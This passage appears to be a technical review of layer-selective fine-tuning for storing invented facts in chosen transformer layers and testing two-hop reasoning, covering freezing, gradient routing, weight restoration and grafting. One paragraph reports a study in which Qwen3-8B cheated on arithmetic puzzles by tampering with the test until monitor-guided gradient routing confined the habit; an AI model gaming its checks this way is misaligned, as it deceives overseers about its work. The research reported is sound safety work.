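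A compromise would be to replay only the marriages of demonstrated triplets. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining on half of the old questions also restored the answers to the other half, which suggests that this could restore access to the other marriages too. The marriages used in the test would still have been trained only in their own layers. Nobody seems to have tried this in a layer-selective experiment, and it wouldn't repair facts that later training had damaged, rather than just made inaccessible.

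Replay data can preserve the model's general abilities without containing any of the invented facts. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with only the beginning-of-text token, and it generated passages resembling its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes in its predictions on those passages. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on science and general-knowledge tests. The penalty still changes the gradient in the trainable layers, but it carries no information about Russ or Hay.

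### Guarded Freezing

Another option is to freeze more weights instead of adding data. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) starts from the problem seen in the toy model, where a frozen part of a network can still fail if trainable parts change its inputs. Aguilar cut the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones in an image-recognition network. With 70% of the neurons frozen, the network was 57% accurate on the old task, 5 percentage points better than with an earlier method that also cut connections but used a different rule for choosing which neurons to freeze. Without the cuts, Aguilar's rule did no better than choosing neurons at random.

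In a transformer, such cuts are hardly possible, because every layer reads from the shared residual stream. For this case, the method, called Guarded Freezing, freezes all the attention weights and then the MLP weights whose changes would disturb the output most. The score for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

where $x_j$ is the input's activation on some sample text and $r_i$ measures how strongly later computation amplifies output $i$. An input that is typically three times as large makes a weight's score nine times as high.

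Aguilar tested this by teaching Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, each in four phrasings, for 40 epochs. Fact recall is the share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer above nine alternatives. Retention is the model's lowest accuracy on any of three general multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 0.25 on this measure, and the original model scored 0.577.

| Frozen weights | Fact recall | Retention |
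|---|---|---|
| None | 0.988 | 0.263 |
| Attention | 0.990 | 0.356 |
| Attention and a random 35% of MLP weights | 0.994 | 0.426 |
| Attention and the 35% of MLP weights with the highest scores | 0.990 | 0.502 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights chosen by Fisher score | 0.989 | 0.511 |

Freezing all these weights did not reduce fact recall, which is further evidence that a model can learn facts almost anywhere. About half of the improvement over freezing attention alone came from freezing more weights, regardless of which ones, and the other half came from choosing them well. The Fisher score, an older measure based on squared gradients, worked equally well within the margin of error.

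These figures measure retention of general ability, so they don't show that the method would stop later training on birthplaces from erasing facts about marriages. The learning rate of $10^{-4}$ was also deliberately high, ten times the one that Balesni and colleagues used.

The idea could still be adapted by computing the scores on the marriage questions after the first stage, then freezing the most sensitive MLP weights in layers 21 to 32 before training the birthplaces. Unlike replay, this can't put marriages in the wrong layers, because it only removes weights from the trainable set. Leaving the attention weights in those layers trainable might be better, since OLMo's late attention heads stored part of the new second-hop facts.

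### Gradient masks instead of stages

Staging exists only because freezing applies to every example in a batch. If each example could update its own set of weights, the marriages and birthplaces could be mixed from the start. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method in *Gradient Routing*. For the experiment on Russ and Hay, the update for the weights $\theta_R$ in a range of layers $R$ would be

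$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{i,R}\,\nabla_{\theta_R} L_i$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the batch and $m_{i,R}$ is 1 if example $i$ may update that range and 0 if it may not. A marriage would have a mask of 1 for layers 3 to 10 and 0 elsewhere. A birthplace would have 1 for layers 21 to 32 and 0 elsewhere. The two-hop examples, which concern only demonstrated triplets, could update every layer, as in the third stage.

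In the toy model, $b$ now changes only in response to the birthplace and reaches 2, while $a$ changes only in response to the marriage and reaches 0.5. The model gets both facts right without training in stages.

It matters where the mask goes. Cloud and colleagues apply it during the backward pass, to the gradients of activations. For any value $v$ in the network, they replace the usual chain rule with

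$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

where $z_i$ is the training example, the sum covers all the values $u$ computed directly from $v$, and $\alpha$ is the mask. With every $\alpha$ equal to 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If one used it to shield layers 21 to 32 from the marriages by blocking the gradient at each layer's output, the lower layers would no longer receive any signal about how those layers respond to them. The factors $I + J$ in the earlier gradient formula would shrink to $I$.

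*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing all the gradients normally, then setting the unwanted weight gradients to zero just before the update. The first formula above uses this version, which is the one that suits placement by depth.

These methods are meant for removing dangerous knowledge. The experimenter directs the knowledge into certain weights during training and deletes those weights afterwards, so the deletion tests how well the knowledge stayed there. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the neurons at first harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on biology text. After a little further training, including on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than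 before the deletion on biology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The result was almost the same when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so related knowledge had gathered in the same neurons, an effect they call absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the weights meant to hold it. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish, and let the stories labelled as Spanish update only one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text had no label and could update all the weights. After they deleted those heads and neurons, the model kept only as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from about 1 million. The share stored outside the intended weights was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights. In a separate test on Wikipedia,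 the method needed about 5% more computation to learn the other subjects equally well.

Both studies trained their models from scratch, while two 2026 papers apply masks to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Hazardous text updates some experts and general text updates the rest, but both update the routers, so the separation isn't complete.

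The closest precedent for an 8-billion-weight model is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Ward and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B, added two sets of new neurons to every layer, and trained it by trial and error on arithmetic puzzles that it could also "solve" by tampering with the test. When a monitor caught the model cheating, only the second set of neurons could learn from that attempt. The full model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but hardly ever after they deleted the second set. When they let both sets learn from every attempt and then deleted the second, the model still cheated in about 22%, so restricting which neurons could learn, and not the deletion alone, had confined the behaviour.

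None of these experiments sent two sets of facts to different depths, and cheating is a habit rather than a set of separate facts. Cloud and colleagues also report that results depend heavily on the choice of data, region and mask. The masked updates needn't lower any single loss, because each range of layers follows the loss on its own facts while the other range changes above or below it. The toy model settles, but a large model might not, so recall of both sets needs monitoring throughout training.

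## Testing where the facts are stored after training

Freezing layers doesn't determine where the model stores the marriages and birthplaces it still recalls after training, because the last stage of each cycle updates every layer. For example, training on the chain-of-thought answers of Balesni and colleagues could give layer 25 a second copy of a marriage used in those answers, and later training could erase the first copy.

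This is much less likely if Russ's triplet is undemonstrated, because the last stage then contains nothing about the marriage. But that stage can still change how the model uses the fact. Suppose layers 3 to 10 write a code for Hay instead of the name, and a later layer translates the code into the name. All the information about the marriage is in the low range, but "Hay" enters the residual stream only after the translation, which may be too late for the birthplace lookup. Training on the 450 demonstrated triplets could teach the upper layers a translation that works for all 693 marriages.

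There is some indirect evidence about how much an all-layer stage rearranges a model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. They measured the effect $I$ of intervening on each connection between two weight matrices, and added up how much these effects changed during training:

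$$D = \sum_{\text{connections}} \left| I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}} \right|$$

The total was much larger for attention than for MLPs. Important components changed even in a task on which the model had scored above 85% before training. If the same holds for the two-hop stage, that stage is more likely to change how attention routes a fact than to move the fact out of the MLPs. But Chen and colleagues studied tasks and didn't track individual facts that they had placed in known layers.

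### Restoring and transplanting weights

Two tests can show which layers recall depends on, and both need only saved copies of the weights. The restoration test checks whether the changes in one range of layers are necessary for recall by returning those layers to their original values and leaving the rest as trained. Feng and colleagues did this with OLMo. The transplant test checks whether those changes are sufficient by adding only them to the original model.

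Let $\theta^0$ be the original weights and $\Delta_R$ the total change in range $R$ so far. The two test models are

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta^0 + \sum_{Q \neq R} \Delta_Q, \qquad \theta_{\text{transplanted}} = \theta^0 + \Delta_R$$

Restoring layers 3 to 10 thus gives the same model as transplanting all the changes outside layers 3 to 10. If the experimenter divides the weights into three groups (layers 3 to 10, layers 21 to 32, and everything else, including the embedding table and the output head), there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations of original and fine-tuned weights. Testing all of them requires no further training.

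The results for one range and one set of facts can be read as follows:

| | Transplant produces recall | Transplant doesn't produce recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Restoration destroys recall** | The fact depends on this range and needs no other changes | The fact depends on this range, but also on changes elsewhere |
| **Restoration leaves recall intact** | This range can produce the answer, and so can the other changes without it | The other changes are enough, and this range alone is not |

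Only the top left result indicates a clean placement. The bottom left result means the model has at least two copies of the fact or two routes to the answer.

Recall of the marriages can also collapse after restoration because of general damage. The upper layers have adapted to the changed lower ones, so restoring the lower layers may disrupt all kinds of answers. Testing each combination on birthplaces and ordinary facts, such as the capital of France, as well as on marriages, can show whether this has happened. If restoring layers 3 to 10 destroys recall of the marriages but not of the ordinary facts, general damage isn't the explanation.

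Similarly, a transplant can fail if the model learned the answer format outside the transplanted layers. The changes in layers 3 to 10 may favour "Hay" over every other spouse, while the model still begins its answer with "The". Comparing the probabilities of all 693 spouses after a fixed opening such as "Russ is married to" avoids this problem.

Neither test shows when "Hay" becomes available, because a frozen layer may translate a code into "Hay", and that layer has no changes to restore. To find that out, the experimenter has to examine activations, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

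### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of undemonstrated marriages that a model recalls during the first cycle, in two runs that differ only in the third stage. Run A follows the standard procedure. Run B also replays all the marriages in the third stage, with every layer trainable, to prevent forgetting.

| Point in training | All changes kept | Layers 3–10 restored | Layers 21–32 restored | Only layers 3–10 transplanted | Only layers 21–32 transplanted |
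|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 (marriages) | 98 | 0 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| After stage 2 (birthplaces) | 80 | 0 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| After stage 3, run A | 86 | 1 | 83 | 79 | 0 |
| After stage 3, run B | 97 | 74 | 90 | 41 | 22 |

The results of the tests in the first two rows are almost fixed in advance. After stage 1, no other layers have changed, so the tests can't fail if the code is correct. After stage 2, restoring layers 21 to 32 brings back the model from the end of stage 1, with its 98% recall. The 80% is the only result in the second row that wasn't known in advance, and it shows that training on birthplaces has made some marriages inaccessible. These early tests are still useful for finding mistakes in the code. If restoring layers 3 to 10 after stage 1 left recall at 30%, some weights outside those layers must have changed, perhaps in the embedding table.

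In run A, the marriages are stored mostly in layers 3 to 10. Without the changes to those layers, the model recalls almost no marriages, and with those changes alone it recalls 79%, close to the full model's 86%. The 7-point gap suggests that a few marriages depend on changes elsewhere in the model.

Run B has better recall, but its placement failed. With layers 3 to 10 restored, the model still recalls 74% of the marriages, so replay must have written many of them into other layers. Some are in the range meant for birthplaces, since the changes in layers 21 to 32 alone are enough to recall 22% of them. The model can recall at least 15% of the marriages ($74 + 41 - 100$) both with only the changes in layers 3 to 10 and without those changes.

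Scoring each marriage separately might save part of run B. The experimenter would keep only those that disappear when layers 3 to 10 are restored and reappear when only those layers are transplanted. At most 26% of the marriages could meet both conditions.

By the second cycle, an all-layer stage has already changed the whole model, so the results after its first two stages are no longer fixed in advance. This makes the tests worth repeating after every stage, for both the marriages and the birthplaces, with demonstrated and undemonstrated triplets scored separately. An average over all 693 marriages could make run A look like a failure if the chain-of-thought answers had copied the 450 demonstrated ones.

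### Dynamic weight grafting

Swapping a range of layers changes them at every token position, so this test can't detect the token-position problem described earlier. The birthplace may be stored in layers 21 to 32, as planned, and still be unusable in a two-hop question because the model looks it up only at the token "Hay".

Dynamic weight grafting, the method of Nief and colleagues, can test this because it swaps weights at chosen positions as well as in chosen layers. For component $c$ (a whole layer or a single weight matrix) at position $t$, it uses

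$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where the experimenter sets $\gamma$ in advance. The algorithm goes through the prompt one token at a time:

1. Put the fine-tuned weights into the components chosen for this position.
2. Run the model on this token and save its keys and values, the vectors through which attention at later positions can read from it.
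3. Put the original weights back and move to the next token.

In the prompt "Hay was born in", grafting every layer at the first token tests whether fine-tuning taught the model to add the birthplace while it processes "Hay". Nief and colleagues call this the enrichment route. Grafting only at "in" tests the recall route, in which the model looks up the birthplace just before answering, using a vector for "Hay" that contains nothing new.

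Activation patching can't separate these routes. If copying the vector at "in" after layer 25 from the fine-tuned model into the original one makes "Showing" appear, an MLP in layer 25 may have looked up the birthplace. But attention in layer 18 may instead have fetched it from "Hay", with layer 25 only passing it along. Patching a vector from the original model into the fine-tuned one removes both contributions. Grafting leaves the layer's incoming vector as it is and changes only what the layer computes from it. If the original weights processed "Hay", any new information in the answer must come from the weights at "in".

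Nief and colleagues tested four small models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They built three datasets, each from 1,000 invented film records. The first combined invented films with real actors, the second used invented films and actors, and the third shuffled real actors among real films. They used ten templates to turn each record into short articles and questions, producing just under 10,000 training examples per dataset. They fine-tuned all the weights, then prompted the models with text such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the co-star's first token was among the model's five most probable tokens.

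Grafting at both the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance in every model, while grafting everywhere except those positions recovered almost none. Results for a single route varied by model. The recall route alone reached 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model, and the enrichment route alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. Grafting every position except the last token gave near-zero accuracy in all the models but GPT-2 XL. The three datasets gave similar results, so it mattered little whether the model already knew the actors or had to overwrite a real cast.

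They also looked for the parts of the model that recall the fact at the last token. This required a model that had learned the task but not the answer. Models trained on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with", so they trained one model on each pair in a single order and another on both orders. They then moved weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, together with the matrices that write attention output to the residual stream, recovered most of the performance. Moving the MLPs without those matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. This is another reason to train whole layers for the birthplaces.

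The scoring was lenient. In one example, Gemma gave the right name, "Robert", a probability of only 1.6%, compared with 36.5% for "a", but "Robert" ranked fourth and was counted as correct. The single routes were weaker under a stricter measure that accepts only the most probable token. They were also weaker after gentler fine-tuning at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and after training on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, though both routes together still worked. Nief and colleagues didn't restrict training to a range of layers or test two-hop questions.

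In the Russ and Hay experiment, one would graft layers 21 to 32 only at the last token of a question about Hay's birthplace. If the model answers "Showing", it can do the lookup at the position where a two-hop question needs it. If the graft works only at "Hay", the upper layers hold the birthplace in a form tied to that token. The same test could help decide whether the high range should start at layer 21 or layer 25.

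### Facts injected into known weights

Researchers who want to locate a fact in an ordinary model usually have no weights from before the model learned it to restore, because the model learned the fact in pretraining. They instead use methods that estimate which parts of the model are responsible. Hase and colleagues found that successful editing doesn't validate these estimates. Restricted training offers a better check because it determines in advance which weights can hold the fact.

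Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the training data of their models ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons across all layers and trained only the weights through which these neurons write to the residual stream. They stopped when the loss fell below 0.05, then asked five localisation methods to find the neurons. If $\Gamma$ is the set of trained neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the set that a method picks, the score is

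$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

The table gives the recall for Pythia 2.8B when each method could pick as many neurons as training had changed.

| Method | How it ranks neurons | 1% trained | 0.1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns which neurons to keep, with each one nearly on or off | 34.3% | 48.5% |
| Slimming | Learns which neurons to keep, allowing values in between | 37.0% | 48.3% |
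| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as activations rise from zero | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| Zero-out | Switches off one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 16.5% |
| Activations | Measures how much each neuron writes | 7.8% | 21.6% |
| Random choice | | 1.0% | 0.1% |

All five methods were far better than chance, but even the best missed more than half of the neurons. The scores may understate how well the methods work, because some of the trained neurons may not help the model reproduce the sentence. If only half of them did, a method that found exactly those would score 50%. Chang and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that it may explain why recall was higher when fewer neurons were trained, since the model could then leave fewer of them unused.

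They also removed neurons from models that had memorised passages in pretraining. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage, but also 14.7% of those in other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing neurons from many layers erased a passage much more effectively than removing the same number from one layer. The exception was layer 1, where removing neurons damaged every passage. Ordinary memories are apparently spread over many layers, so it is harder to assume that a fact will stay in one range of layers once all layers are trainable.

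A later benchmark, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), uses the same idea on a larger scale and includes a final tuning stage. The researchers trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups, and training on a group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on ordinary text could update all the weights. They then taught the models to answer questions about these details by training only the last two layers, which they had kept out of all six sets of weights.

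A staged experiment could take the same precaution by training only layers 11 to 20 in the two-hop stage. Neither range would then change after the model had learned its facts, unless the stages were repeated. But the restriction might make two-hop answers harder to learn, so the experiment would need a comparison with a two-hop stage that trains all layers.

Boglioni and colleagues used their models to test unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the set that held the facts had changed more, or more in the expected way, than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so a score of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed the answers best but scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the correct set of weights scored 0.915, and the two suppressed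 the answers almost equally well. An unlearning method can therefore remove a fact from a model's answers while barely targeting the weights that held it.

To see whether the details were really gone, they trained the models briefly on other invented people and asked for the deleted email addresses again. Many came back after unlearning with the two weaker methods, some after SimNPO, and fewest after the method that was told the right weights. (For phone numbers and driver's licences, the last two did equally well.)

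The restoration test avoids the difficulty of finding the right weights, because it subtracts exactly what training added. But a model that fails to answer after restoration may still contain a copy of the fact and be unable to retrieve it. Running the retraining test described earlier on the restored model can check for this.

### Redundancy and compensation between layers

Restoring layers one at a time can lead to the wrong conclusion even when each measurement is correct. Suppose layers 5 and 8 each store enough about Russ's marriage for the model to answer "Hay". The model would still recall the fact with either layer restored, but not with both restored. An experimenter who tested only single layers would conclude that neither matters. Chang and colleagues saw a related problem with zero-out, which ranks neurons by the damage from removing each one alone. It was not the best method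 for choosing a group of neurons to remove together.

Later layers can also react to the removal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, it averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which in a 32-layer model includes layers 3 to 10 but hardly any of layers 21 to 32.

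They then multiplied one layer's contribution by different factors before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution instead, partly replacing it.

A linear approximation shows how this distorts removal tests. Suppose a layer writes $u$, and the next layer responds by adding $\lambda u$. Together they contribute

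$$u + \lambda u = (1+\lambda)u$$

If $\lambda = -0.5$, removing $u$ changes the stream by only half of $u$, so the test underestimates how much the first layer wrote. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the test overestimates that amount by half. Patrawala and colleagues found that, in pairs of layers with strong opposition, $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the directions in which the first layer wrote most. At −1, nothing of $u$ remains after the next layer, even if that layer has already used it.

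These experiments removed the outputs of layers, not facts or fine-tuned weights. Patrawala and colleagues note that the replacement effect may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, and that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Restoring weights is a milder intervention, because the layer still does what it did in the original model. Compensation can't create an invented fact, so if a model still names Hay with layers 3 to 10 restored, other weights must hold the information. But compensation can strengthen a weak trace of the fact, so intact recall doesn't mean that the remaining copy is as strong as the one removed.

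It is therefore better to restore the whole range before testing single layers. The experimenter can also remove the changes gradually, by setting the range to $\theta_R^0 + s\,\Delta_R$ and lowering $s$ from 1 to 0, while recording both accuracy and the probability of "Hay". If there is a second copy of the fact or strong compensation, accuracy may stay at 100% while the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6, and a test that measured only accuracy would miss the change.

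## What success or failure to combine facts shows

Suppose an experimenter trains the marriages into layers 3 to 10 and the birthplaces into layers 21 to 32, and the model then answers "Showing" without first writing "Hay". If a second model with the ranges swapped fails, the first placement is sufficient for latent two-hop reasoning in a model trained this way. It doesn't follow that ordinary models store facts in that order, or that they fail because they store them in the opposite order.

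Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-layer model that couldn't use a fact as the second hop of a two-hop question if it had seen that fact only on its own. When they trained just layers 6 to 8 on those facts, in a special form described below, the model began to answer these questions. Changing the upper layers was therefore enough to let it combine the facts. But 3.5 million steps of ordinary training hadn't produced such a change, so this success isn't evidence that ordinary training stores facts that way.

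A failure is harder to interpret than a success. If fine-tuning stored the facts in the intended layers, the null result of Balesni and colleagues is strong evidence against layer order being the only obstacle. It is much weaker evidence against layer order being one of several obstacles.

To see how much weaker, suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that order is an obstacle and that it isn't. Let $q$ be the probability that, if order is an obstacle, nothing else stands in the way. Correcting the order then leads to success with probability $q$. If order isn't an obstacle, something else caused the original failure, and correcting the order can't help. After the experiment fails, the probability that order is an obstacle is

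$$\frac{\tfrac12(1-q)}{\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

With $q = 0.9$, this is 9%, so the failure is strong evidence. With $q = 0.2$, it is 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

$q$ may have been low in this experiment for at least four reasons. The facts may have moved after training, or the birthplaces may have been in an unsuitable range. The training data may have done too little to make the model combine facts. Or the model may have represented Hay in a form that the second lookup couldn't use.

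### Facts that moved after training

The last stage of each cycle updated every layer, so it could have undone the placement. That alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because even scattering the facts at random would have left nearly half of the pairs in the right order. Accuracy would have fallen to chance only if the stage had moved almost every marriage fact above the birthplace fact it was paired with.

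More plausibly, the marriages stayed in place but "Hay" became available too late, as in the earlier example where a higher layer translates a code into the name.

### The range for the birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues probably trained the birthplaces in layers 13 to 24. OLMo could hardly use new second-hop facts that it learned in its first 24 layers, so the birthplaces may also have been hard to use.

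This inference draws on two different experiments. Both models have 32 layers, but layers with the same number may not have the same function. Feng and colleagues also left layers 1 to 12 trainable, and each of their questions involved only one new fact. The comparison is a good reason to repeat the staged experiment with a higher range of layers, but it doesn't show that the original range caused the failure.

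Some evidence comes from Llama 3 8B itself, for facts it learned in pretraining. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) investigated when the model needs the bridge entity. In questions such as "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Lena Hart is", the vector at the end of the description ("the country of citizenship of Lena Hart") should represent the bridge entity, a country. Shi replaced this vector, one layer at a time, with the one the model forms for the right country in a sentence like "This is about Japan".

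The replacement raised the model's accuracy on such questions from 3% to 26%, compared with 33% when the question named the country. It worked best up to layer 10 and less well after that. Shi then took questions that the model answered correctly and blocked all attention to the bridge from a given layer upwards. With attention blocked from layer 18, the model still answered 95% of them correctly.

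For known facts, the bridge has to be in place by about layer 10, and the model has finished collecting it by about layer 18. A second lookup in layers 19 to 24 would fit this timing, so the range for the birthplaces looks more suitable than the OLMo results suggest. The range for the marriages may instead have been slightly too high. It extended to layer 12 or 13, so a marriage stored near the top of that range could have produced "Hay" too late.

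### Too little pressure to combine facts

A model can learn the answers to 450 two-hop questions by memorising them. To explain why a model might combine facts instead, Wang and colleagues count the items it has to store. Their main dataset had 38,000 facts that could be combined and 273,600 two-hop training questions about them. Memorising everything means storing 311,600 items. Combining facts means storing at most 76,000, with each fact stored once in the lower layers and again in the upper ones. Training slowly moves the model towards the solution that stores fewer items.

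Combining facts offers no such saving on the 450 demonstrated triplets. A model that memorises the answers must store 900 facts and 450 direct answers, or 1,350 items. A model that combines facts must store the same 900 facts and second copies of the 450 birthplaces, which is also 1,350. If layer-selective training has already put the birthplaces in the upper layers, the second copies are unnecessary and the total for combining falls to 900. But storing 450 extra items is trivial for a model with 8 billion weights.

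Wang and colleagues found that the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts strongly affects how fast a model learns to combine facts. At a ratio of 7.2, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had answered at most 9.2% of new questions correctly. It needed about 50 times as many steps to answer almost all of them. At a ratio of 18, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. The ratio is 0.5 among the demonstrated triplets of Balesni and colleagues, who acknowledge this as a possible reason for the failure to combine facts. They also set weight decay to zero, and Wang and colleagues found that more weight decay speeds up the shift from memorising to combining.

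More triplets of the same kind wouldn't raise the ratio. The facts have to overlap. If $k$ facts lead to each bridge entity and $m$ facts lead on from it, the ratio is

$$\frac{km}{k+m}$$

With one spouse and one birthplace, this ratio is 1/2. Reaching 7.5 would take 15 facts linking other people to Hay and 15 facts about Hay. For example, Hay could be Russ's spouse, someone else's employer and a third person's neighbour, and could have a birthplace, a profession and a favourite food.

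Low pressure isn't a complete explanation, because models can combine some facts without any two-hop training. Balesni and colleagues showed this with "semi-synthetic" questions, which link a new fact to one that the model learned in pretraining. They taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked when Nadia's favourite language was released or who created it. There were 17 sets of about 20 facts, and the training data contained only the first-hop facts.

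The models recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts about the real entities. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. In preliminary experiments, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the use of paraphrases did not explain why the models were so much better at combining a new fact with one about a real entity than at combining two invented facts.

A higher ratio may also be insufficient. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, accuracy stayed at zero at every ratio for facts that had never been part of a two-hop training question. The birthplaces in the test of Balesni and colleagues are facts of this kind. Layer-selective training might help, since it can put such facts in the upper layers, which ordinary training doesn't do. An experiment that combines controlled placement with a high ratio would therefore be worthwhile.

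### Hay as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues propose that the model represents the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is an output, and training produces a vector that makes "Hay" the next token. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is an input, and training attaches the birthplace to the vector that results from reading the word. To answer a two-hop question without a chain of thought, the model has to use the first vector in place of the second, but training on single facts does nothing to make them alike. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

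They tried to encourage the model to identify the bridge entity internally. While training Llama 3 8B on all the question types together, they took the vector $h$ after layer 10 at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse", and added a second loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss and $c$ is a small weight. In one version, $L_{\text{aux}}$ was the loss for predicting "Hay" by applying the output head to $h$. In the other, it decreased as $h$ became more similar to the input embedding of "Hay", the vector that represents that token at the model's input.

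Neither version improved direct two-hop accuracy. The model learned to keep both losses low on the training questions, but on the test questions the prediction loss was around 10 and the cosine similarity around 0.2. Guessing evenly among the 693 spouses would give a prediction loss of only 6.5. So on the test questions, the model had not even approximately identified bridge entities such as Hay at layer 10. Because the experiment failed at the first hop, it can't show whether a well-represented bridge entity would have helped with the second.

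The model did better when the two facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first. Direct accuracy was then above zero, and the loss stayed better than chance even when unrelated text separated the facts. Llama 3 8B without any fine-tuning also answered some questions when the prompt contained both facts among the facts about ten other triplets.

Both results are compatible with a mismatch between the two forms of "Hay", but they don't favour it over the other explanations. In a shared document, "Russ" comes before "Showing", so the model can learn a direct link between them and needs no second lookup. When the facts are in the prompt, attention can retrieve them from there instead of from the weights.

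### Upper layers that only pass on an answer

The way the model learns the *second* fact can also cause a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues studied the upper layers (6 to 8) of their 8-layer model. When the model recalled a single fact, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer, and the upper layers did little more than convert it into an output. A linear function could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the vector after layer 5, and blocking attention to the subject in the upper layers made little difference.

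Two-hop questions required the same upper layers to look up a fact using the bridge entity. Blocking their attention to the position that held this entity reduced accuracy almost to zero. So training on single facts had prepared these layers for a different task, passing on an answer that had already been found.

Layer-selective training solves part of this problem. If the lower layers are frozen while the model learns the birthplaces, they can't be trained to retrieve "Showing", so the upper layers have to retrieve it. But the upper layers learn to do this from the vector that the lower layers form when "Hay" is in the prompt. In the two-hop question, they instead receive the vector that the model forms at "Russ's spouse", which may differ.

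The special form of training mentioned above deals with both problems:

1. Run the model on two-hop questions from the training data, and save the layer 5 vectors that represent each bridge entity and each second relation.
2. For each fact that the model has seen only on its own, feed the saved vectors for its subject and relation directly into layer 6.
3. Train layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answer from them.

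Zhang and colleagues alternated this procedure with ordinary training to preserve what the model had already learned. Accuracy rose substantially on questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop training question. The procedure took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training. This kind of layer-selective fine-tuning works, and it controls the form of the input as well as where the model stores the fact.

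In a related experiment, they trained the upper four layers on the facts, presented as ordinary input embeddings. The model then answered nearly all the questions where only the second fact had been seen on its own, but about 4% of those where both facts had been seen on their own. Training the lower and upper halves separately on the same embeddings raised accuracy on the harder questions to 15%. The undemonstrated triplets in the Russ and Hay experiment correspond to these harder questions.

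### Training the bridge to match what the second hop uses

Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches a model to say a new fact but not to represent the new entity in the form needed for the second hop. Most of the evidence comes from altered facts about real people. For example, the model learns that someone is now a citizen of Japan and is then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models each answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly. Many of the wrong answers were "Japan".

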